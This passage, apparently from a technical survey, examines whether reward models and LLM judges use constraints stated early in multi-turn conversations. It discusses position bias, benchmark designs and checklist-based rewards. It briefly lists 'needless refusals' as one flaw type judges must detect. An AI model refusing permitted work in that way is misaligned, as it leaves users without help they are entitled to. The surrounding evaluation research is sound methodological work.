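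The first result is the better guide to average accuracy on chats of moderate length, but it is weak evidence about cases like the student's, where one early message reverses the right choice. The second result is closer to such cases, but the information that a memory system skipped could be anywhere in the dialogue, so the low scores don't show that the earliest turns are the hardest to use.

Other differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the pairs. The shortest MemoryRewardBench items have 8,000 tokens, more than a seven-message WildFeedback conversation can have under the 300-word limit. Its judges compare records of memory updates instead of replies, and such records are an unfamiliar kind of text. The two studies also have no model in common. A direct comparison would test the same models on natural and constructed pairs of replies with equally long histories.

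### Newer tests of multi-turn judgement

Several other studies have built pairs of replies for multi-turn evaluation. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on cognitive behavioural therapy, using 118 counselling cases of six sessions each. The better reply in each pair is the counsellor's own from the source case. The worse one was written by a language model instructed to include a subtle fault, such as not listening or making the client lose hope. Three practising therapists agreed with the labels on 86%, 92% and 94% of a sample of 200 pairs.

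The best scalar model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was right on 86.5% of pairs overall. It picked out the counsellor's reply from five candidates 67.0% of the time. The average of these two measures rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may handle the accumulated context better in later sessions.

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence of that, because the reward models never receive the full history. Their input contains a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the most recent messages, so the input for a late session isn't necessarily much longer than for an early one. The sessions also cover different stages of therapy, some of which may be easier to judge. Every better reply comes from a source case and every worse one from a model following the benchmark's instructions, so a reward model might sometimes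 tell them apart by style.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSIC* that common preference data gives reward models too little training on whole conversations. Most pairs have only one turn, and the multi-turn ones usually differ only in the last reply. To add pairs that differ in more than the last reply, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro simulate two continuations of the same conversation for up to five turns. In one continuation, a hidden change to each user message made the assistant's answers worse. The researchers added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones.

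They then used the resulting reward model to choose the best of two, four or eight replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred these conversations to those produced using a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates. However, Gemini had also generated the training pairs, so the reward model may have learned preferences particular to Gemini.

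These pairs also differ from the student's case because the two conversations diverge early and the worse one contains a poor answer at every turn. A reward model could rank them correctly by detecting any one of those answers, without connecting a late reply to an early instruction. Li and colleagues also limited the conversations to 2,048 tokens, so the method has not yet been shown to help with long histories.

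*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests that connection more directly. Each item pairs two conversations about the same scientific or financial document, one of which contains a single flaw in a single turn. In one of the seven kinds of flaw, the assistant gives a plausible answer that breaks an earlier user instruction. In another, it contradicts something it said in a previous turn.

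The design prevents some shortcuts. GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, so a judge can't find the flaw just by looking for the one passage that differs. Both conversations also contain the same kind of challenge. For example, if the flaw is a forgotten instruction, the user in the better conversation also gives an early instruction, and the assistant follows it.

A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the kind of flaw. In a conversation of five exchanges, guessing would succeed once in 70 attempts (2 × 5 × 7). The researchers fit the Bradley-Terry model to judges and pairs together and convert the strengths to Elo ratings, as in chess. A judge rated s then succeeds on a pair rated d with probability:

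P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − s) / 400))

Of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, at 1959, and gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, at 762. The hardest flaw was failing to ask about an ambiguous question, with a median rating of 1525. Invented answers and needless refusals were the easiest, at 849. Forgotten instructions and self-contradictions fell between 849 and 1475, the rating of disorganised answers. These ratings imply that, on a typical pair involving a forgotten instruction or a self-contradiction, Gemini succeeds at least 94% of the time and gpt-oss-20b at most 38%.

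By May 2026, the best judge could usually find a broken early instruction and name the turn where it happened, at least in conversations written to test this. Stronger general models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four revised prompts did not close the gap. Tang, Liu and colleagues attribute its result to a setting that lets the model decide how long to think, which they believe led it to settle on an answer too early.

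A judge's rank also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, Opus rose from eleventh to third and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first.

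## How position in the conversation affects the score

A judge that picks the nine-paragraph reply for the student may have missed the five-sentence rule because the rule came so early in the conversation. Or it may favor whichever reply comes second in its prompt, in which case the rule's position didn't cause the mistake. Papers call both problems "position bias". The table lists four position effects and the change that isolates each one.

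| Effect | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the candidates | Which reply the judge reads first | The conversation and both replies |
| Turn position | The turn that contains the decisive fact or fault | The fact or fault, and the number of turns |
| Place within a reply | Where in the reply an error appears | The error and the length of the reply |
| Last-turn grading | Whether earlier replies can also earn credit | The conversation and the criteria |

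The evaluator chooses last-turn grading, whereas the other effects are usually unintended. All four tests require the whole conversation to fit within the input limit, because a judge can't use an early turn that software has cut.

### The order of the two replies

A pairwise judge reads both replies in one prompt, so the standard test is to swap their order and see whether it still picks the same one. Most of the open models in *MemoryRewardBench* often changed their choice. A scalar reward model passes this test automatically because it scores each reply separately.

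In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues evaluated 15 judges on more than 150,000 instances using three measures. Repetition stability measures how reliably a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt. Position consistency measures how often it picks the same reply after the replies swap places, and preference fairness measures whether it favours one position. Repetition stability matters because some verdicts change by chance, as Sun and colleagues found with judges of computer-using agents.

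A judge can be inconsistent without leaning towards either place. Suppose the order decides its verdict on 40 of 100 pairs. If it picks the first reply in 20 of these pairs and the second in the other 20, it chooses each place equally often overall. When every pair appears in both orders, the two measures are related as follows:

share of verdicts for the first place − share for the second = share of pairs where the first place always wins − share where the second always wins

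The gap between how often a judge picks the first reply and how often it picks the second gives only the minimum share of pairs that the order decided. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models for creative writing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first reply about 60% of the time, a gap of 20 points, so the order would have decided at least 20% of the pairs. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a gap of 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on multi-turn spoken conversations. The gaps for human raters and two other models were below 3 points and not statistically significant.

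Training can weaken a judge's preference for replies in one position. *Writing-Zero* trained a judge that initially favoured the second reply, but its preference moved towards an even split during reinforcement learning.

How an evaluation reads the judge's verdict can also exaggerate order effects. To save time, some evaluations take the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token instead of letting it write an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin their answers with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the shortcut tended to pick whichever reply came first. Across 924 such pairs from all the judges they tested, 89.7% of the shortcut's verdicts changed when the replies were swapped, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer in full.

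The shortcut changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. A judge that always picks the first reply is right in one of the two orders, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same while the order effect grows, and only a swap test reveals that growth.

### The turn that contains the fault

To test how an unsafe turn's position affects the score, Ivry and Watanabe had GPT-4o rewrite 100 safe spoken dialogues so that each new version had one unsafe turn. GPT-4o did this for every turn, in eight categories of harm and at five levels of severity, which produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues. The judges then scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

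The study's sensitivity measure is the smallest average drop in score that unsafe content causes at any level of severity. If s_0 is the average score of the safe dialogues and s_i is the average at severity level i, then:

sensitivity = smallest value of (s_0 − s_i) for i = 1 to 5

For example, suppose safe dialogues average 0.80 and the five unsafe levels average 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. The smallest drop from the safe average is 0.10, at the mildest level, so the sensitivity is 0.10 even though the judge scores severe content much lower.

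Ivry and Watanabe then compared dialogues whose last turn was unsafe with dialogues whose first turn was unsafe:

position bias = sensitivity to an unsafe last turn − sensitivity to an unsafe first turn

They calculated this for each dialogue length from three to ten turns and averaged the eight absolute values. The table gives results for two judges that received exact transcripts, one of which was tested both with and without audio.

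| Judge | Input | Sensitivity | Average absolute position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | text | 0.457 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2-Audio | text | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2-Audio | text and audio | 0.231 | 0.294 |

Llama was the most sensitive judge in the study, but its sensitivity at the first and last turns differed by an average of 0.310, about two thirds of its overall sensitivity. Adding audio hardly changed Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity but made its position bias ten times as large. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that combining audio with text and lengthening the input both amplify this bias. Audio isn't necessary for a large bias, though, since Llama received only text.

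Position had less effect on some judges' specificity, which is the share of the ten pairs of harm severity levels that a judge puts in the right order. The average difference between the first and last turns was 0.016 for Audio Flamingo 3 with text and audio, 0.037 for MERaLiON with audio alone, and 0.141 for Llama with text.

These averages use absolute values, so they don't show whether early or late turns had more influence. The paper plots the results for individual turns and lengths but does not tabulate them. Some judges had a similar bias at every length, while others became more biased as the dialogues got longer. There are only about a dozen dialogues of each length, so a value as small as 0.029 could be due to chance.

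Moving an unsafe turn can also change what the dialogue means. A reader may take a threat in the first turn as a joke if nine friendly turns follow it, but a threat in the last turn has nothing after it to soften it. A judge could therefore score the two dialogues differently even if it used every turn equally well.

*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence a judge, found no effect of turn position in one experiment. The researcher placed five turns slanted towards a "no" verdict among 45 balanced turns, then asked two small language models to judge code. The average bias score was −0.36 with the slanted turns at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread out (p = 0.91). With 50 slanted turns, the score was −0.39, so adding more slanted turns barely increased the bias.

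This result makes a universal recency bias less likely, but it doesn't mean that a judge would catch the student's rule in the first message. The slanted turns all pushed towards the same answer, and five had as much effect as fifty. The student gives the rule only once, so a judge that misses it can't pick it up from a later turn.

### An error inside a long reply

Text can also be far from the end of the input because the reply itself is long. Huang and colleagues studied this in *Long-form RewardBench* with a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short text at different places in a much longer one. Gemini 2.5 wrote replies to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted a false statement or harmful phrase into one copy of a reply and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in another copy. Because the copies are otherwise identical,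 a reward model can rank them reliably only by reacting to the inserted text.

The number of insertions grew with length, from one in a 1,000-token reply to eight in an 8,000-token reply, for a total of 36 per instruction. Across 100 instructions and two kinds of error, that makes 7,200, which matches the published number of pairs, so each pair probably contains one error. The paper's description could also mean that the longer replies contain several errors. In that case, a model would have more chances to detect an error in a longer reply, and length would seem less harmful than it is.

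Huang and colleagues ran the test on one scalar model and one generative judge. The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was robust to reply length but more accurate when the error came near the end. The generative judge, GPT-4o, did relatively well on replies of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally became less accurate as they grew longer. It had the most trouble with errors in the middle of a reply. Because the test covered only one model of each type, the results may not hold for other scalar models or generative judges.

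The test is easier than the student's case because a false date or a harmful phrase is a fault wherever it appears, and a model can detect it while reading that sentence. To apply the five-sentence rule, a model must retain it and compare it with a reply thousands of tokens later.

### Grading only the last turn

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) grades only the last reply in each conversation. The benchmark contains 718 simulated conversations with users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Of these, 419 have several turns, nearly always three messages from the user. Each conversation has a rubric that a model drafted and a clinician revised. Three language models read the whole conversation and vote on whether the last reply meets each criterion. The researchers exclude earlier replies because they argue that a criterion met only in an earlier reply doesn't help the user.

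The researchers also tried to find out how replies changed from turn to turn. Three clinicians rated 492 individual replies for safety and for whether they were fit to send. Rein and colleagues measured agreement with κ, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no more than chance. The clinicians' κ was 0.64 on the rubric criteria for the last reply, but only about 0.03 on safety and 0.05 on whether a reply was fit to send. Rein and colleagues therefore withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis.

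The two figures come from different questions, so they don't show that earlier replies are harder to judge than the last one. The turn-by-turn ratings were overall opinions, while each rubric criterion covered one specific thing, such as whether the reply gave a crisis line.

κ can also be low when raters agree on most items. If each clinician had called 95% of the replies fit to send, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. A κ of 0.05 would then correspond to about 91% agreement. The same happened with one type of rubric criterion, disclaimers, where the clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time but κ was only 0.27. Even so, a κ near zero means that the clinicians did not reliably pick out the same bad replies, which is what a turn-by-turn analysis needs.

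Rein and colleagues compared their rule with a credit-anywhere rule on 1,500 judgments from 41 multi-turn conversations. The credit-anywhere rule counts a criterion as met if any reply in the conversation meets it, except for harmlessness, which every reply must meet.

| Rule | Agreement with clinicians | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | 91.2% | 0.810 |
| Credit anywhere | 83.2% | 0.612 |

Switching to giving credit anywhere in the conversation changed 202 judgments, 193 of them from "not met" to "met". The drop in agreement implies that about 161 of the new judgments contradicted the clinicians' labels and about 41 matched them.

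The clinicians had been told to grade the last reply, so this comparison doesn't show that doing so is the better rule. The researchers present it as a check that the judges followed the instruction. Labels from clinicians who had not been told which replies to credit would be a fairer test.

The better rule probably depends on the criterion. If an assistant gives the number of a crisis line in its first reply, the user still has it two messages later. Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations in which a model recognised the crisis but missed a recommended resource. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, an earlier reply had offered a way to reach human help that the last reply left out. Counting these replies as failures may be too strict.

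The opposite problem would arise with the student. A credit-anywhere rule would count "answers in at most five sentences" as met because the earlier answers were short, even if the last one ran to nine paragraphs. A standing rule needs to be scored like harmlessness, where one bad reply is enough to fail.

### Possible causes

Most current reward models are built on language models with causal attention, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the model processes the student's first message, it has no access to the later question or the reply. This could make early text harder to use, but it doesn't imply a recency bias, because every later token can also draw on the early ones. This explanation is inferred from how language models work in general. GPT-4o's weakness in the middle of long replies also resembles a known pattern in language models, often called "lost in the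 middle", rather than a simple preference for late text.

Evidence from one reward model suggests that a preference for late text can arise without causal attention. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question shifted results by 2% to 28%. One model, based on DeBERTa, favoured the last option even though DeBERTa's attention runs in both directions. This model also performed at chance on ordinary mathematics answers, so it may have relied on order because it could not judge the content.

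Another possible cause is that a scalar reward model reads its score at the last token. Fein and colleagues intervened on the hidden state at that point. They estimated a direction p, of length one, that separates examples by position, and then removed it from the hidden state h:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the position bias, which shows that information about position reaches the final hidden state and affects the score. It doesn't show that reading the score there caused the bias. Nikulkov changed where the score is read without varying where the decisive evidence appears. Training two copies of a model, one that reads the score at the last token and one that averages over all tokens, and comparing how they respond to early and late evidence could test whether the readout position causes the bias.

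Huang and colleagues suggest that their scalar model did better on late errors because of its training data. The two sequences in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only afterwards, so the model may learn to focus on the later part. They did not test this explanation. It could explain why a model attends to the reply more than to the history, but not why errors at the end of a reply are easier to detect than those at its beginning, since two independently written replies usually differ from their first sentence onwards.

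In *MUSIC*, Li and colleagues came closer to testing the role of training data by adding pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. But they did not measure whether the resulting reward model made better use of early turns, so the effect of such pairs on recency bias remains unknown.

### Recency bias in text reward models

No published study appears to have directly measured whether a text reward model gives more weight to later turns. Huang and colleagues' needle test comes close, since a scalar model did better on late errors, but all the errors were inside one reply. Ivry and Watanabe varied the turn and used a Llama judge that read text, but the judge was a general language model that rated the safety of a whole dialogue, not a reward model trained to score replies. Fein and colleagues varied the order of options within a question.

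A direct test could move the student's rule and keep everything else the same. The tester would put "answer in at most five sentences" in the first, tenth or twentieth message and make sure that all nineteen earlier answers were short enough to fit every version. The total number of tokens would stay at about 3,000, and replies A and B would not change. The tester would then measure how far reply A leads in each version:

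recency effect = lead of reply A with the rule in the last message − lead with the rule in the first

This difference cancels out the parts of the score that depend only on the history or only on the reply. A positive difference across many conversations would mean that the model gives a rule more weight when it comes late. The rule should say that it applies to every answer, because otherwise a reader could reasonably treat a recent request as more relevant than an old one.

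The tester would also need a version without the rule. If reply A's lead were the same without the rule as with it in the first message, the model would be ignoring the early rule. If the lead were the same in all the versions, the recency effect would be zero only because the model ignored the rule wherever it appeared.

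## Checklists for constraints stated early in a conversation

A judge that reads the student's whole conversation has to find the five-sentence rule before it can apply it. With a rubric, a person or another model reads the conversation beforehand and writes the rule down as a criterion, so the judge only has to check the reply against it. A checklist is a rubric made up of yes-or-no questions.

### The student's rule as a checklist item

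The checklist item for the student's rule would be "Does the reply have at most five sentences?" With this item, the judge needs only the question and the reply, about 120 tokens for reply A and 920 for reply B, and can skip the 3,000 tokens of history. The answer is yes for A and no for B, wherever in the conversation the student gave the rule. A program that counts sentences could replace the judge.

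A checklist item brings the rule closer to the reply and also limits the question to that rule, so a general preference for detailed answers has less room to affect the verdict. Closeness is not always enough. When Mao and colleagues placed the decisive sentence directly before the reply, their scalar reward model still scored mostly by the reply alone.

The other items on the list still matter. Suppose its author adds three more:

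| Item | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| At most five sentences | yes | no |
| Explains the main causes | yes | yes |
| Gives dates | no | yes |
| Mentions historians who disagree | no | yes |
| Share of items met | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Reply B wins again because it meets two items that the student never asked for. Without those items, A meets both of the remaining ones and B meets one. Some systems give a reward only if a reply meets every item. Under that rule, both replies get 0 on the four-item list, so the scores don't distinguish them. On the two-item list, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

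Language models often break this kind of rule. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested nearly the same case. The user's first message asks for at most five sentences in every answer, the next turns cover unrelated topics, and the last message invites a long reply. GPT-4o kept to the limit 96% of the time when the rule and the question came in one message, but in 63% of these longer dialogues. GPT-4o-mini fell from 93% to 24%. In one example, the model used thirteen sentences to explain the rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire.

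Myung concludes that length alone is not the main cause, partly because accuracy peaked at 96% in dialogues of ten turns. That figure appears in the results for a different task, choosing the right tool. For the five-sentence rule, accuracy was 40% at five turns and 25% at eleven, with ups and downs in between, so length could still have a modest effect.

### MultiChallenge and its one-question rubrics

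The best-known evidence that checklists help judges comes from *MultiChallenge*, a benchmark that Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues released in January 2025. It contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, with an average of five turns and about 1,230 words. It includes only conversations in which at least three of six leading models failed. Each conversation tests one of four abilities and comes with a single yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone.

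In one conversation, the user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. The judge must answer whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Under the paper's general rule, "yes" means a pass, but here "no" does, so each checklist item needs to record which answer counts as a pass.

The researchers measured two ways of judging against human raters' verdicts. In the baseline, the judge received the full conversation and general criteria for the ability under test. In the other version, it received the question. The last two columns give the percentage of the judge's verdicts that matched the human ones.

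| Ability | What the last reply must do | Conversations | Raw conversation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | Follow an instruction from the first message | 69 | 44.44 | 92.26 |
| Inference memory | Use an earlier detail about the user without a reminder | 113 | 37.53 | 94.62 |
| Reliable versioned editing | Revise the right earlier version of a text or plan | 41 | 31.82 | 94.85 |
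| Self-coherence | Stay consistent with the assistant's earlier answers | 50 | 31.05 | 94.12 |
| Overall | | 273 | 37.33 | 93.95 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the overall figures as 36% and 93%. Either way, the baseline is worse than a coin flip, and the human pass rates help to explain why. Human raters passed only about 23% of the six models' replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have matched them about 77% of the time. Let s be the share of good replies that a judge passes and t the share of bad replies that it fails. Then:

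agreement = 0.234 · s + 0.766 · t

The baseline judge's agreement with people was 0.373. Even if it had failed every good reply, it could have caught at most 49% of the replies that people had failed, so it passed at least half of them. If it passed every good reply, it also passed 82% of the bad ones. A judge that has lost track of the early turns is likely to make this error, because most of the replies look fine as answers to the last message.

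The high pass rate for "fail everything" also changes how impressive 94% agreement is. The automatic verdicts with questions had nearly the same overall pass rate as the human ones, so chance agreement is about 64% and κ is roughly 0.83, which is still strong.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter input, and much of the gain may come from having a person do the reasoning. The people who wrote the questions had already read the conversation and worked out what mattered, and they were told to write questions that current models could answer. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out examples for which even the question was too hard. They also found no visible relation between the number of turns and the success of the models writing the replies.

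Writing checklist items by hand is slow. Trained annotators needed 73.6 minutes per test example when they started from a machine-written draft and 154.4 minutes when they started from scratch. These times cover the whole example, including the conversation, but they may help explain why developers rarely have people write items for large training sets.

The benchmark's publisher, Scale AI, has since revised it. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that a new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised agreement with human raters by more than five points over the previous pipeline. A gain that large from 93.95% would mean almost perfect agreement, so the previous judge had probably done worse on newer models' replies than on those of the original six. Although the questions had been written by people and reviewed twice, the researchers also revised 54 tasks, about a fifth of the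 benchmark, by tightening the questions and removing cases in which several different replies could reasonably pass.

In the same update, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest overall, at 65.67%, and reached 81.96% on inference memory. Editing earlier versions was still the hardest skill, with a best score of 57.50%.

### Rules that accumulate over fifty turns

MultiChallenge checks one thing at the end of a short conversation. SEQUOR uses 50-message conversations in which several rules can apply at once, and the judge checks every reply. Canaverde and colleagues extracted rules such as "don't use any pronouns" from real chats and filtered them down to 1,446. They removed rules that models tend to follow without being told and rules on which three judges often disagreed. They also left out rules about content, so SEQUOR covers form and style but not constraints like the nut allergy.

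The test sets differ in how they introduce the rules. The table shows the average drop in accuracy from the first turn to the fiftieth across the eleven models tested.

| Test set | How rules arrive | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One rule in the first message | 26% |
| Tuples | Three rules in the first message | 38% |
| Add | One rule at first, then another every 5 or 10 turns, up to three | 63% |
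| Everything | Random additions and replacements | 27% |

In a fifth set, Replace, a new rule replaces the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returns to its first-turn level each time, then falls faster than it did after the first message.

The script that builds each conversation gives the judge the active rules. The judge checks the reply against each one separately, and the turn counts as a success only if the reply follows all of them.

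Part of the fall in Add comes from this scoring. The reply must follow one rule at the start and three later on, and the judge makes mistakes. In a separate test on single-turn answers, GPT-oss-120B, the judge in the main experiments, caught 98.8% of violations but accepted only 88.3% of replies that followed the rule. If its errors were independent, a model that followed all three rules would score about 69% (0.883³), compared with 88% for one rule.

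This can't explain the difference between Add and Tuples. Once the third rule has arrived, both have three active rules, yet accuracy is lower in Add. Distance from the reply can't explain it either, because two of the rules are closer to the reply in Add than in Tuples. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining earlier rules or combining them with new ones. In the Everything set, every active rule appears within the previous 15 turns, so the fall there isn't due to rules dropping out of the input.

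The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% in Single, Replace and Everything, but 25% in Tuples and 40% in Add.

### Keeping a list of active constraints

Outside a benchmark, no script records which rules apply. A developer who wants to use checklists on real conversations needs a procedure that builds the list and keeps it up to date. Suppose the student changes the rules along the way:

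| Step | Student's message | Active list afterwards | A way the step can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 1: at most five sentences per answer | five sentences | The rule seems to cover only the first answer |
| Add | 8: always give dates | five sentences; dates | The new rule replaces the old one |
| Amend | 12: up to eight sentences is fine | eight sentences; dates | Both limits stay on the list |
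| Revoke | 15: no more dates, please | eight sentences | The item on dates stays on the list |
| Resolve a conflict | 18: explain this one in detail | eight sentences, suspended for one answer | The limit disappears for good |
| Check | 20: why did the Republic collapse? | eight sentences | The judge miscounts |

Extraction matters most, because a rule that never reaches the checklist can't affect any score. The extractor also faces the original problem of reading a long history, which the judge no longer has to do. If it misses a rule, the effect is the same as cutting the early turn that stated the rule.

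He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this step in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert-written rubrics, then compared the rubrics it wrote for new prompts with expert ones. The F1 score rose from 0.639 to 0.790. This score combines the share of generated items that match an expert's with the share of expert items found. If the model finds each expert item with a 79% chance, independently of the others, it produces a complete list for only about a quarter of conversations with six items (0.79⁶ ≈ 0.24). Some mismatches may be harmless differences of opinion about what belongs on the list. *AdvancedIF* doesn't report a separate score for multi-turn conversations.

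An extractor can avoid reading the whole conversation at once by updating the list after each message. It then needs only the current list, the new message and perhaps the previous exchange. But errors persist in the list. With 99% accuracy per update, twenty updates would all be correct about 82% of the time.

Extraction has a practical advantage over judging from the full history: a developer needs to do it only once per conversation. In Baldo and colleagues' training runs, the policy wrote sixteen replies to each history, so one list would serve all sixteen. That could justify paying for a stronger model, or for a person to check the list.

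Tracking changes is difficult for small models. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, built conversations of four to eight turns in which users add, amend and withdraw rules. They describe the state after turn t as a pair:

S_t = (A_t, R_t)

A_t contains the active rules, and R_t contains "tombstones", which are rules that the user has withdrawn or replaced. The researchers asked an untrained Llama-3.1-8B to write this state before each answer. The state it wrote matched the true one 0.3% of the time. The model left out rules, invented others from the content of the task and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty. Its answers followed 59% of active rules, compared with 79% when it answered without writing the state first.

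The model mostly learned to track familiar types of rules. After two stages of fine-tuning, it wrote the exact state on 92% of turns in conversations like its training data, but on only 51% when a third of the rule types were new.

A checklist that only grows can also penalise a reply for breaking rules the user has withdrawn. In an example from *TurnFlow* (2026), a user plans an anniversary dinner with several restrictions for the guests, two of which later cease to apply. Such a checklist would penalise a menu that is now acceptable. Varshney and Yadav found that models writing replies also tend to keep following withdrawn rules, which they call relapse. The untrained model relapsed in 13.0% of measurable cases in the harder test. When they gave it a correct list that included the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, relapse rose to 38.0%. With a list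 of active rules only, it was 14.8%.

This suggests keeping tombstones in the record but leaving them out of the prompt. They need to stay in the record so that a later pass through the history doesn't revive an old rule. The experiment tested models that write replies, so we don't know whether judges make the same mistake.

Varshney and Yadav measure relapse only for rules that the model satisfies by chance at most 10% of the time. If the student withdrew the sentence limit and the next answer had four sentences, that wouldn't show that the model was still following the old rule, because short answers are common anyway.

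Following the later message is reasonable when two messages from the same user conflict, but not when a user's message conflicts with the system message. The training data in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a method for training language models after pretraining, includes conversations in which the user challenges the system message's requirements and the model must keep to them. A checklist therefore needs to record who set each constraint as well as when.

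Users sometimes state a constraint as a plain fact. A dinner guest's nut allergy becomes a constraint only when the user asks for desserts, so an extractor that searches for commands will miss it. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long dialogues, addresses this by deriving its checklist items from both the known facts and the final question. It then inserts 5 to 40 or more irrelevant turns, none of which may change the correct verdict, so the distance to the decisive fact can vary without any change to the checklist.

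Each item must also contain any facts the judge needs. To answer "Is the reply consistent with earlier answers?", the judge has to reread the conversation. In one MultiChallenge conversation, the assistant explains that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi, and the user later assumes that the only step left is to choose a book. A usable item would be "Does the reply mention registering the e-reader?"

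The last step, checking the reply against the list, is easier than reading the whole conversation, but models still make many errors. Llama 4 Maverick reached an F1 score of only 0.515 against human labels when He and colleagues asked it to check replies against expert rubrics. Fine-tuning on human evaluations raised the score to 0.656, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Long lists may cause more errors if the judge reads all the items at once, since judges in MemoryRewardBench stopped improving after receiving about a quarter of the requirements.

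*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find badly worded items in advance. The item's writer grades a sample reply by hand and compares the result with the judge's verdict. The writer then edits the reply so that the correct verdict reverses, and checks that the judge's verdict reverses too. One item required a poem without alliteration, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The writer fixed the item by defining alliteration more precisely.

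### Rubrics as rewards for multi-turn training

The results of a judge's checks against a list can serve as a reward. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick this way, using prompts written by people and rubrics from their fine-tuned generator. They tested it on AdvancedIF, their own benchmark of 1,645 dialogues. Of these, 736 test whether the model follows instructions carried over from earlier turns. These 736 dialogues average 7.7 turns and six criteria for the final reply. A reply passes only if it meets all its criteria.

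| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex single-turn instructions | 60.7 | 66.4 | +5.7 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier turns | 51.0 | 56.4 | +5.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system message | 42.4 | 51.5 | +9.1 |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 | +6.7 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 | +2.9 |

The gain on earlier instructions is about as large as the gain on single-turn ones, so the training doesn't seem to have closed the gap between them. The smaller gain on MultiChallenge better indicates how well the method generalizes to conversations from another source.

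Mehta and colleagues obtained a larger gain on MultiChallenge without any multi-turn training data. Experts wrote 1,000 single-turn prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria, and the researchers used most of them to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Its score rose by 10.1 points on MultiChallenge and by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF. On MultiChallenge's instruction retention tasks, it rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Because the training prompts had no earlier turns to remember, much of the earlier failure must have come from difficulty handling many requirements rather than from distance from the early instructions. The starting models differ greatly in size, so it is hard to say whether Mehta and colleagues' rubrics are better than He and colleagues'.

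Training a model to follow rules better can also make it more likely to follow rules that have been withdrawn. Varshney and Yadav also trained their Llama model on single-turn constraints. In the harder test, it then followed 85% of active rules instead of 80%, but relapse rose from 13.0% to 16.4%. Training the model to track the list raised relapse further, to 24.6%, even though the model often correctly wrote down that the rule no longer applied. Relapse fell to 9.4% only after a further stage that used preference pairs in which the worse reply follows a withdrawn rule. Pairs about active rules alone raised it. Similarly, a reward built from a list of active items doesn't penalize the model for continuing to follow an old one.

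The way a system combines the items into one number also matters. *ImpRIF* (2026) averages over n items that a program checks and m items that a model judges:

reward = (n · share of program-checked items met + m · share of judged items met) / (n + m)

*Rufus-Air* gives a positive reward only when the reply meets every checklist item. He et al. compared this all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of items met. The all-or-nothing reward gave the best average on AdvancedIF, 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for the share-based reward. They suggest that the all-or-nothing reward encourages the model to satisfy the whole list and is less sensitive to errors on single items.

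Their results for earlier instructions show the opposite, with 64.4% when the reward is the share of items met and 56.4% when it is all-or-nothing. However, the share-of-items model scores only 49.8% on complex single-turn instructions, while in every other published result for this model, those score higher than earlier instructions. The 64.4% and 49.8% may have been swapped in the table. If so, the all-or-nothing reward was better for earlier instructions too.

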